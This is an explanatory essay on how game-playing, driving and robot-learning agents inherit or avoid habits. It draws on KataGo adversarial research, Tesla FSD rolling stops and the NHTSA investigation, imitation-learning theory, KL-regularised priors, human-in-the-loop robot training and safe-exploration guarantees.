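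Agents can now learn to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer, a program that learns to predict how the game will respond. Every Dreamer agent that the researchers trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps. The two projects trained their agents differently, so comparing them does not show how much the videos helped. It does show that the earlier attempt to learn from scratch failed partly because of its learning method.

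### KataGo's blind spot

A program that learns without human records can still have blind spots. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to anticipate replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

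The team's first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After they added a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new one against the patched program, and it learned to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

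The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer help.

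Repairs have worked only against attacks that KataGo had already encountered. Its developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring trick was under way, and the original adversary then won none of its 50 games against one updated version. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 simulations.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two others. Retraining an adversary raised its win rate against KataGo's defended network from 0% to 92%. In the second defense, KataGo went through nine rounds of learning to resist one adversary and then facing a new one. The last adversary won 90% of games, but only 42% when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. The third defense replaced the network's design because KataGo's developer suspected that the original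 design evaluated groups of stones too locally to cope with a large ring. The new design lost 78% of games at 65,536 simulations per move.

These defenses did make attacks harder. Against the program after nine rounds, an adversary that started from an early stage of training won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only itself meets few strategies it would not choose. The data center model that gathered its own data without deliberately exploring had a similar fault. But neither Go project trained KataGo on human games for comparison. Such games might not have helped, because the ring trick fails against people and skilled players therefore have little reason to try it on each other.

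More varied opponents may be a better remedy. AlphaStar trained in a league that included agents dedicated to finding the others' weaknesses, and including these agents raised the main agent's rating from 1540 to 1824 in the team's tests. However, Vinyals and colleagues note that their matches against people did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

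### Practice without consequences

All of these programs could fail as often as necessary while learning. The Minecraft agent played about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or roughly 25 years, in a world with lava and monsters, and each death only ended the episode. The score also covers nearly everything that matters in a game, so a habit that loses games shows up in the results. In a factory, a dangerous shortcut can go years without consequences.

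*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) returned to the Minecraft diamond task with an agent that could not practice in the game and had to learn from about 2,500 hours of the paid players' recordings. The researchers had physical robots in mind, because running a half-trained policy on a robot poses the same problem as running one in a chemical plant. Learning only from recordings rules out the kind of practice through which AlphaGo Zero found its new openings and Wang and colleagues' adversary found the weakness in KataGo.

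## Driving: learning from people who roll through stop signs

A driver can roll through stop signs for years without a crash or a ticket, and an agent trained on recordings of those drives will learn the rolling stop as the normal way to cross an intersection.

In August 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive in a car running version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driver-assistance software. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports his account of how it worked. Version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of hand-written control code, while version 12 had almost none. No line told the car to stop at a stop sign. Instead, Tesla had trained a neural network on videos from its customers' cars so that the car would drive as people do.

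At one intersection, the car slowed for a stop sign without stopping and drove over the painted stop marking. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team, said data that Tesla had analyzed showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

Rolling through stop signs is unsafe, and learning from better drivers would not necessarily solve the problem, since careful people do it too. The 0.5% is Tesla's own count, and any such figure depends on how slow a car must be to count as stopped.

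In February 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because engineers had deliberately written a rolling-stop feature into an earlier version of the software. The feature let the car pass through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected nobody nearby. Tesla switched it off with a software update. Engineers cannot do the same with a habit that a network has learned from video, because no single line of code produces it.

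### How much reward a full stop needs

The formula for the KL penalty, prior probability times exp(reward/β), gives a sense of how strongly the habit resists correction. Let the prior policy make a full stop with probability 0.005 and a rolling stop with probability 0.995, and let Δ be the extra reward for a full stop. Then

new odds of a full stop = (0.005 / 0.995) × exp(Δ/β).

For the car to make a full stop half the time, exp(Δ/β) must equal 199, so Δ must be β log 199, or about 5.3β. For full stops at 99% of signs, Δ must be about 9.9β. Since 0.5% may be too low for the share of full stops in the logs, the table also shows results for higher shares.

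| Full stops in the logs | Extra reward needed to stop half the time | Extra reward needed to stop 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.3β | 9.9β |
| 5% | 2.9β | 7.5β |
| 20% | 1.4β | 6.0β |

Even if Tesla's figure were wrong by a factor of 40, the extra reward needed for reliable stopping would fall by only about 40%.

This habit is easier to correct than the failure to soak the burnt pan, because the cloned policy still makes a full stop at about one in 200 signs. That is often enough for the car to learn through practice that stopping earns more reward, provided that the reward function favors full stops. If it counts only collisions and travel time, practice will probably strengthen the habit, because rolling through is faster and seldom causes a crash.

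Engineers can also change the data by counting every recorded full stop 199 times. This gives the clone even odds of making a full stop without any reinforcement learning, and has the same effect on the probabilities as an extra reward of 5.3β. The calculation illustrates the size of the problem but may not describe Tesla's method, because Tesla has not published enough about its special training to show whether it used either approach.

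### The federal investigation into FSD's traffic violations

In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened investigation PE25012 into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the case, lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, with no deaths.

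Most of the reports concern red lights or the wrong side of the road. In six crashes, a Tesla ran a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of these crashes caused injuries. Another 18 complaints and one media report describe cars that did not stop properly at a red light, did not stay stopped, or displayed the wrong signal. Two crash reports, 18 complaints and two media reports describe cars entering or trying to enter lanes of oncoming traffic. Fewer reports describe cars going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a lane meant for going straight.

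NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a December letter to Tesla, raises the count to 62 complaints, 14 reports that manufacturers must file after certain crashes, and four media reports. It also adds violations at railroad crossings to the alleged defect. As of September 2, 2026, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA's first stage of investigation, and had not led to a recall, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). A separate NHTSA investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility covers nine other crashes, one of them fatal.

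Neither the NHTSA documents nor the press reports trace any of these violations to human training data, and some details suggest other causes. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action, which suggests a problem with that intersection more than a general driving habit. At least some cars stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the intersection, which people rarely do unless they are turning. Sina reports that investigators took this as a sign of bad decisions rather than a failure to see the light. NHTSA did not draw that conclusion in its opening document, and signal detection is among the things it will assess. The investigation also covers older versions of FSD, which relied on hand-written code.

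Rolling stops are not among the main types of violation in either document, but that does not show that Tesla's extra training worked. Most of the reports come from complaints, and drivers who roll through stop signs themselves have little reason to complain when their car does it. They are also unlikely to intervene, although Tesla classes FSD as a system that a fully attentive driver must supervise. The power station operators who checked DeepThermal's advice were a weak safeguard for the same reason.

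Crashes are also hard to interpret. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal collision in New Jersey in July 2025. Tesla told NHTSA it had verified that a driver-assistance system was engaged, but it redacted parts of its crash data. These facts don't show whether the software failed to detect the stop sign, misjudged the other car or copied something that people do.

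### What good drivers never show

Recordings of good drivers also leave out dangers such as drifting and skidding. A driver who keeps to the middle of the lane never shows how to get back to it, and one who slows down before an icy bend never shows how to recover from a skid.

Dean Pomerleau recognized this problem in one of the first projects to steer a vehicle with a neural network. In *ALVINN* (1989), he trained a small network on computer-generated pictures of roads, and it then steered a van along a 400-meter path through woods at half a meter per second. He planned to train later versions on a person's driving, but warned that they would also need examples of returning to the center of the road after a mistake.

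Asking the driver to swerve on purpose was a poor solution. The driver would have to turn off the recording during each swerve, so that the network didn't learn to swerve, and turn it back on for the recovery. This would have to be repeated many times, possibly in traffic. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau instead used a program to make 14 more images from each camera image, showing the road as it would look if the van were slightly to one side or pointing in a slightly different direction. The program then calculated the steering that would bring the van back, so the network could learn to recover from errors the driver had never made.

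### How small errors compound

Without such examples, a clone that is accurate on the recordings can still drive badly. A small steering error moves the car to a position that is rare in the logs, where the clone is less accurate and likely to make a larger error. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the clone errs with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert visits, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by an amount proportional to εT², because one early mistake can affect every later step. If the clone could always recover immediately, the excess would grow only in proportion to εT.

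Suppose the clone makes ten steering decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong. If it recovers immediately, it makes an average of 0.6 bad decisions in a one-minute drive. If it never recovers, it spends an average of about 15 seconds of the drive in trouble. In a two-minute drive, a clone that recovers makes twice as many bad decisions, an average of 1.2, but one that never recovers spends more than three times as long in trouble, about 50 seconds.

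More recordings of the same kind reduce ε without supplying the missing recoveries. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works in rounds:

1. Train a clone on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the clone drive, and record the situations it gets into.
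3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new clone, and repeat.

The clone's own mistakes now determine which situations the expert demonstrates. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, the extra error grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The researchers tested DAgger in a racing game where the track floats in space and a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the correct steering. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

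The learning method and the goal were the same in both cases, so the lack of recoveries in the records was the main cause of the falls. But DAgger lets a half-trained policy drive, which is harmless in a racing game but could kill someone on a road. It also requires people to say how they would steer, even though they can't feel the car respond. Developers of robot arms often use a variation in which a person takes over and corrects the robot.

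### Synthetic mistakes in ChauffeurNet

At Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) returned to Pomerleau's approach with far more data. They trained their network, ChauffeurNet, on 30 million examples of human driving, or about 60 days at the wheel. The network received a simplified view from above, showing the road, traffic lights and other vehicles, and predicted where the car should go next. Even though other software handled perception and the pedals, pure imitation could not cope with complex situations.

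The team created mistakes by taking a stretch of real driving, pushing the car out of position in the middle, and fitting a smooth path from where it had been before the push to where it ended up. Some of these paths ran off the road or into other vehicles, and the team kept them so the network would encounter such situations. They gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one, because otherwise the network might learn to drive erratically.

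But copying a path that ends in a collision would teach the network to collide. The team therefore added penalties for predicted paths that overlapped another vehicle or left the road. On some training examples, they switched off imitation and trained the network only on the penalties and similar terms. In simulation, the network with these additions could steer around parked cars and recover from a bad starting position where simpler versions failed. It also drove a real car on a test track.

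Synthetic mistakes cover only the hazards engineers think of. Pushing a car sideways in the data can teach the network to return to its lane, but not how tires behave on ice unless the engineers also model the ice.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Records can mislead an agent by containing too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera inside a car that films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained to predict braking from this video can do very well by watching the light, because a driver who is braking will probably still be braking a moment later. When the network takes over, nobody is pressing the brake, so the light stays off and the network does not brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is covered in the training video, the network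 has to learn to brake from seeing the pedestrian.

A light that comes on because of braking cannot be a reason to brake. The recordings alone cannot show this, because the light and the braking always occur together, and more recordings of the same kind will not help. The cooling-plant model whose predictions did not depend on the plant's controls had a similar fault, and prediction error did not reveal it there either.

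The researchers reproduced the effect in several simple control problems and Atari games. They trained clones on demonstrations from skilled programs, with and without the program's previous action added to the input. For the games, they printed that action on the screen as a number. A skilled program often repeats its last action, so the clones that saw the previous action could predict the next one well by copying it. When these clones acted on their own, they scored much lower than the clones trained without it.

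To fix this, the team trained one network to act on many different subsets of the inputs by hiding inputs at random during training, then searched for the subset that worked. In one version, the program tried different subsets in the game and compared the scores. In another, it found situations where the subsets led to different actions and asked the expert which action was right. Both versions recovered much of the lost performance. Like Box's plant experiments, they work because they deliberately break a pattern that always holds in the records.

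Bansal and colleagues had found the same problem at stop signs. Their network's input included the car's past motion, and a human driver who is about to stop has usually begun to slow down. The network could therefore learn to stop only when the car was already slowing. When the network was driving, nothing would start the slowdown, so the car would never stop. The team removed the past motion from half of the training examples, which forced the network to use the rest of the scene.

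A car can run a stop sign either because people do so in the recordings or because the network has learned the wrong reason for stopping. Extra examples of full stops address the first problem but may not fix the second, because a network that relies on past motion could still learn from them that a car stops after it has started to slow.

### Waymo's test of imitation and reinforcement together

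Reinforcement learning lets a driving policy learn from the consequences of its own mistakes, if it can practice in a simulator. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested this at Waymo in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, using more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities. The simulator recreated recorded scenes, with the policy controlling one car while the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

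The reward was simple, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Such a reward leaves out most of what makes driving acceptable to other people, so the team combined it with imitation. Leaving aside a term that encourages some randomness, the policy q maximizes

expected future reward + λ × average of log q(human action),

where the average runs over the human recordings and λ sets the weight of imitation. A policy trained only to imitate would maximize the second part alone.

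The team sorted test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes, which are common in the recordings. In the hardest scenes, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures (collisions or departures from the road) than imitation alone. This is good evidence that human driving data left gaps that practice could fill. But the simulated road users could not react to the policy's car, so the figure may not hold in real traffic, where other people brake, swerve or wave someone through.

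The imitation term also differs from the KL penalty used in the stop-sign calculation. Maximizing the average of log q(human action) is the same as minimizing the reversed penalty KL(p‖q), where p is the human policy and q is the new policy. The new policy can therefore learn an emergency maneuver that is absent from the logs, but the penalty becomes infinite if it assigns zero probability to something people do.

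For a single stop sign, the best balance is the one at which r(a) + λp(a)/q(a) has the same value for both actions. With full stops at 0.5% in the logs, the car stops half the time when the extra reward for stopping is

λ × (0.995/0.5 − 0.005/0.5) = 1.98λ.

To stop 99% of the time, it needs

λ × (0.995/0.01 − 0.005/0.99), or about 99.5λ.

The corresponding figures under the other penalty were 5.3β and 9.9β. An imitation term like Waymo's therefore makes a bad habit easier to weaken but much harder to eliminate, unless the developers remove the habit from the recordings or reduce the weight of imitation at stop signs. Waymo's reward in this experiment also would not have favored a full stop, because a car that rolls through an empty intersection doesn't hit anything or leave the road.

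### Practice in simulated cities

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same combination to a network that drives directly from camera images. The network first learned to imitate human drivers, then practiced in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. Training in these reconstructions rewarded it for avoiding collisions and for staying close to the human driver's path, and still included imitation so that the network would drive like a person. In reconstructed streets it had not seen before, its collision rate was one third the rate of methods based on imitation alone.

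Rewarding a policy for staying close to the human path helps when the person drove well, but it also reinforces the person's habits. Rowe and colleagues (2025) trained *Poutine* on about 94 hours of recorded driving, then refined it with reinforcement learning on fewer than 500 scenes in which people had rated possible paths for the car. The model came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge for driving from camera images. A rater may prefer a full stop even if they usually roll through stop signs themselves, so ratings could correct a habit that recordings would reinforce. Whether they do would depend on what the raters considered good driving.

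*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) used no human driving data in training. Its policy learned by driving among copies of itself for 1.6 billion simulated kilometers. The policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, including tests on recorded traffic with human drivers, and averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. As in Go, skilled performance did not require human records, at least when the simulator supplied the positions of the road and other vehicles. A policy trained this way can't inherit rolling stops from human drivers, but it will make full stops only if its designers reward them or write them in as a rule.

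## Robot arms: practicing from human demonstrations

Engineers often start teaching a robot arm a new task through teleoperation. A person steers the arm remotely, for example with a 3D mouse or headset, while software logs the camera images, joint positions and commands. Engineers train a policy on these demonstrations, then let the arm practice and reward it when it succeeds.

Like recordings of good drivers, these logs contain few failures or near misses. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of five real-world tasks from 20 successful demonstrations. A person who always slides a memory card neatly into its slot never shows how much force is too much. The demonstrations also cover only a small part of the positions and forces the arm can produce. A policy that imitates them can make small errors that compound until the arm is in a situation the demonstrations don't cover. Practice could teach the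 arm what to do there, but a prior policy can stop it from learning.

### How a cloned policy becomes falsely certain

A motor command is a number on a continuous scale, so a cloned policy often outputs a bell curve, or Gaussian, for each one. The curve's mean is the most likely command, and its standard deviation measures how far commands spread around the mean. In a situation nobody recorded, many commands are plausible, so the curve should be wide.

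Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that it tends to be extremely narrow instead. The trouble develops in four steps:

1. Training makes the recorded commands as probable as possible. In recorded situations, the width of the curve comes to reflect how much the demonstrators varied.
2. Training does not check the width anywhere else. The network's limited capacity goes into fitting the demonstrations, and away from them the curve collapses almost to a single command.
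3. During practice, the robot enters these unrecorded situations, where the single command is often a poor one.
4. The KL penalty treats the narrow curve as strong evidence of what an expert would do, and heavily penalizes any other command.

For a new policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a prior with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the divergence is

KL = log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − 1/2.

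Suppose the two means differ by 0.3 and σ is 0.1. In the table, only the prior's width, σ₀, changes. The last column is the slope of the divergence, (μ − μ₀)/σ₀², which measures how strongly training pulls the new mean back toward the old one.

| Prior's standard deviation | KL divergence | Pull toward the prior's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 30 |
| 0.03 | 53.9 | 333 |
| 0.01 | 497 | 3,000 |

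Shrinking the prior's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the penalty about 110 times as large, even though the two policies' preferred commands are as far apart as before.

The robot can reduce this penalty by copying the prior's command and by narrowing its own distribution of commands, but narrowing removes the random variation it explores with. The best policy is proportional to the prior probability times exp(reward/β), so a narrow prior keeps the robot close to the prior's command. If reward rises by g for each unit of the command, the best mean is μ₀ + gσ₀²/β, where μ₀ and σ₀ are the prior's mean and standard deviation. With g/β = 10, the robot moves 0.1 away from the prior's command when σ₀ is 0.1, but only 0.001 when σ₀ is 0.01.

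Learning can also become unstable. Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training update, grows without limit as the prior's variance approaches zero. An overly large update can ruin a working policy.

To isolate the effect, Rudner and colleagues gave simulated walking robots a prior whose mean commands achieved 60% of the best possible performance. They kept those commands fixed and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients grew sharply, and learning slowed, became unstable or failed. At even smaller variances, the gradients became too large for the computer to represent.

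### A prior that widens away from the data

To fix this, Rudner and colleagues replace the neural network in the prior with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes each prediction by comparing the new situation with the recorded ones. Its probability curve is narrow near the demonstrations and returns to a wide default far from them. The KL penalty therefore keeps the robot close to the expert's behavior near the demonstrations and leaves it free to explore elsewhere. They call this model non-parametric because its capacity grows with the data, whereas a network has a fixed number of parameters.

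The researchers tested the new method on three simulated walking robots, using 15 demonstrations per robot from a trained program, and on a simulated five-fingered hand. The hand had to turn a pen to a target angle or unlatch and open a door. It had 25 successful but imperfect demonstrations of each task and earned a reward only for completing it. The new method learned better than earlier ones on all three walkers and matched or beat them on the hand tasks. It opened the door 90% of the time after 100,000 steps of practice. The previous leading method needed four times as many steps, and most of the others learned nothing useful.

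A further test on the door shows that the width of the curve was responsible. The researchers gave several priors the same mean commands, which opened the door about 80% of the time on their own, and changed only how each prior estimated its width. With the Gaussian process, practice raised success to nearly 100%. With widths from neural networks, including two designs meant to measure uncertainty, the penalty made the robot do worse than the original commands, and success never exceeded about 20% and later declined.

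All the neural networks in that test already had a minimum width for their action distributions, but this was not enough, because the width has to grow with distance from the data. The demonstrations and reward were the same throughout, so the learning method was at fault. Demonstrations of every possible situation would have hidden the fault, but nobody can record them all.

With 15,000 recorded steps, the Gaussian process lengthened each round of training from 12 seconds to 47. All the tests were in simulation, and the policies did not have to work from camera images, which many real arms rely on. Like the add-one counts for the burnt pan, a wide curve also permits dangerous commands as readily as harmless ones.

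### A prior learned from the robot's own practice

*Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains its prior on the agent's own experience as it practices, so the "expert" in the title is not a person. Gao and colleagues argue that a prior trained on fixed recordings is only as good as those recordings. At each step the prior proposes ten actions, and the method picks the one with the highest estimated value. Training then pulls the policy's action toward the chosen one, with a strength that depends on the squared distance between them. In the researchers' tests this worked better than a KL penalty, most clearly on a simulated humanoid.

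Across eight standard simulated control tasks, the method scored on average 26% higher than the algorithm it was built on, but the pull had to fade. The researchers reduced it by 3% every 20,000 steps, which left about 5% of it after two million steps. When they reduced it by only 1% each time, about 37% remained at the end and performance was noticeably worse.

Like KataGo, the agent could still develop a blind spot from its own experience. In a toy problem with positions from 0 to 1,000, the best rewards were around position 800. The agent stopped exploring beyond that point, and its value estimates above 900 were wrong.

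### What people add by correcting the robot

Other researchers collect more human data while the robot practices, instead of removing it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that learns on real arms. It usually starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a classifier that detects success from camera images. A person watches the arm practice and, when it gets stuck or into trouble, takes over with a 3D mouse.

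HIL-SERL stores the demonstrations alongside the corrections. Each training update takes half of its examples from this store and half from practice. The method doesn't penalize the robot for departing from the demonstrations, so the robot can learn from human behavior early on and later abandon it for something better.

The tasks included assembling a computer motherboard, fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms, and flipping an object in a pan. On nearly every task, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. Imitation averaged 49.7%, although on most tasks it had the same number of demonstrations and a comparable number of corrections. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation.

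Tests on three of the tasks show what each ingredient contributed:

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Imitating demonstrations and corrections | 29% | 41% | not tried |
| Practice with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the memory card and dashboard tasks, many more demonstrations could not replace corrections. As in DAgger, the corrections began in situations the robot's own mistakes had produced. The flipping task did not need corrections, and a person could hardly have intervened during such a quick movement. Corrections without practice were not enough. Through practice, the robot learned to let go of a badly held USB plug and grip it again, and to retry after someone forced its gripper open.

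Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over from the robot for long stretches and finishing the task for it. Doing so makes the robot's value estimates too high, probably because the mistakes that prompted the takeover then appear to lead to success.

### Robot models that learn from experience

Larger systems now use similar methods. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The company Physical Intelligence trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots.

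For each new task, the team fine-tunes the model on demonstrations and lets it practice, with an operator correcting some attempts. People label each attempt a success or a failure. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and the team uses its predictions to mark each action as better or worse than a set threshold. The model trains on all the actions with their marks. When it runs, the team asks it for the better kind of action, so it can learn from failures without copying them.

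On espresso making and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. Success exceeded 90% on every main task except the varied laundry. The gains on T-shirts and shorts came from practice without corrections, while box assembly used practice and corrections.

Practice also corrected a specific fault, which was folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The team laid out the shirt in a way that often led the model to make this mistake, and counted only folds with the collar up as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the model succeeded 97% of the time. This shows that a clear reward can change a learned habit, though the team did not test whether the habit came from the demonstrators.

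In theory, the method's ideal policy still only reweights the mixture of human and robot behavior in the data, favoring the actions most likely to be improvements. An action with zero probability in that mixture stays at zero, as soaking did for the burnt pan. Human corrections can add such actions. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that exploration otherwise depends on the model's own randomness and is largely greedy. They also say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes, because taking over disrupts the task and operators cannot reliably improve details such as speed.

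### When the corrections are flawed

Amin and colleagues mark every human correction as good. That assumption fails on a humanoid robot, where an operator has to match the posture of a whole body and two hands before taking over. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and several universities, reports that even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hands back at first. A policy trained to imitate all the corrections hesitated too, and did worse than one trained only on demonstrations.

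The engineers' own method separates the awkward start of each correction from the recovery that follows, and trains the policy to favor actions that lead to better results. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. These figures come from only 20 trials per policy for the whiteboard and 30 for the toaster.

*BEE* (2026) addresses human corrections that may be precise in one direction of movement but arbitrary in another. Its method predicts how consistently people would correct each part of a movement, then keeps the robot close to the corrections where people agree and gives it more freedom where they vary. It averaged 91.2% success across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. Like the Gaussian process, this method loosens the human prior where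 the data give little guidance. But people can agree on a bad habit, and the robot would then have little freedom to depart from it.

### Demonstrations that cause damage

A robot can complete a task and still break something. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots learn this damaging behavior from human demonstrations. They added damage to two household simulators, giving each object a health score that starts at 100 and falls with excessive force, heat or contact with water. Operators recorded 90 demonstrations across five tasks, half while they could see the health scores and half with only the ordinary video.

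Policies trained on the recordings without health scores often finished the task but caused damage, as did policies trained on all the recordings together. A policy trained on the full set finished wiping a countertop every time, but kept every object's health above 95 in only 35% of its runs. Removing the damaging recordings made the policies much safer, and they still finished almost as often.

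The researchers then moved policies to a real arm for two of the tasks, shelving a cereal box and pouring water near a laptop. Each policy had ten trials per task.

| Training data | Completed | Completed safely | Behaved unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded without health scores | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| All recordings, with damaging ones removed | 75% | 65% | 15% |

The tests compared different demonstrations of the same tasks, so they are direct evidence of an inherited unsafe habit. The evidence is still limited, because the physical test had only 20 trials per method and the operators had worked in a simulator where they could not easily see the damage. People steering a real arm over a real laptop would probably take more care.

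Rewarding only task completion can produce the same fault without any human data. When Balaji and colleagues trained a simulated robot from scratch this way to place a plate, almost none of its runs were safe. With a penalty for damage, more than 80% were. The penalty also helped robots that had started from demonstrations, raising safe completion from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, but only from 13% to 33% for shelving the cereal box. For the cereal box, the researchers left the cloned policy unchanged and only steered its random inputs, which may have limited how far the robot could depart from the cloned behavior.

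Most robot studies would not detect such habits, because they mainly report whether the task succeeded. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends also reporting safety incidents and how often people had to intervene. Developers would still have to decide what counts as harm. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) points out that a spill may be a serious hazard in an older person's home but a lesser one in a factory.

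Deleting the damaging recordings also removes the robot's examples of what causes harm, so it may stop copying an unsafe habit without learning to recognize the danger. *OSIL* (2026) instead trains a policy on examples of behavior to avoid, but warns that the policy may not learn to avoid unsafe behavior missing from those examples. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) generates the missing failures by disturbing a simulated arm. It trains a monitor on the resulting safe and unsafe movements, and the monitor steers the real arm back when it predicts that the task is about to fail.

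## Exploring with a trusted fallback policy

Some designs go further than Ahmed and Begum's monitor by including a complete, cautious policy that takes over when further exploration looks too risky. If developers derive that policy from logged data, the records determine what the agent does in the most dangerous situations.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prove a safety guarantee for a method of this kind, which they call SOOPER. It treats the task as a constrained decision problem, in which every step earns a reward r and incurs a cost c. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes

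expected sum of γᵗ r(t), subject to expected sum of γᵗ c(t) ≤ d,

where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later steps count for less, and d is the safety budget. Because the two scores are separate, the agent cannot make up for a crash by finishing sooner. In the team's main physical test, a remote-controlled race car has to reach a goal behind three tires, and hitting a tire costs more the faster the car is going.

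### When the agent hands over control

SOOPER learns a model of how the world responds to its actions. In practice, the model is a group of neural networks trained on the same data, and SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ.

Before each real action, the agent estimates the cost still to come if it takes that action and the fallback policy acts from then on. The estimate is pessimistic and includes a penalty for uncertainty. The agent adds it to the cost so far and takes the action if the total is below the budget. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and in the version that Wendl and colleagues analyze, it stays in control for the rest of the episode.

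Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 4. The model predicts a further cost of 3, and the uncertainty penalty is 5. The total is 12, so the fallback takes over. After more practice nearby, the penalty falls to 2 and the total to 9, so the agent may now try the same action. The set of permitted actions grows as the model improves.

The agent does its riskier exploring inside the model, where it earns a bonus for reaching situations on which the networks disagree. A simulated run ends wherever the fallback would have taken over in reality, and the final reward is then a cautious estimate of what the fallback would have earned from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback wherever it can safely earn more on its own. In tests on two tasks without these early endings, the agent had no signal that it was triggering the fallback,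 and its costs stayed high.

### What the guarantee assumes

By the theorem, with high probability, the agent keeps its expected cost within the budget in every training episode. The main assumptions are that the true behavior of the world lies within the model's plausible range, and that the fallback policy stays within the budget under every model that was plausible at the start.

The guarantee covers the average cost. With a budget of 10, a policy with a cost of 5 in nine runs out of ten and 50 in the tenth is acceptable, because its average is 9.5. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular situations, such as never entering a certain area, to future work. They also prove that the agent's average shortfall against the best safe policy shrinks toward zero as training continues.

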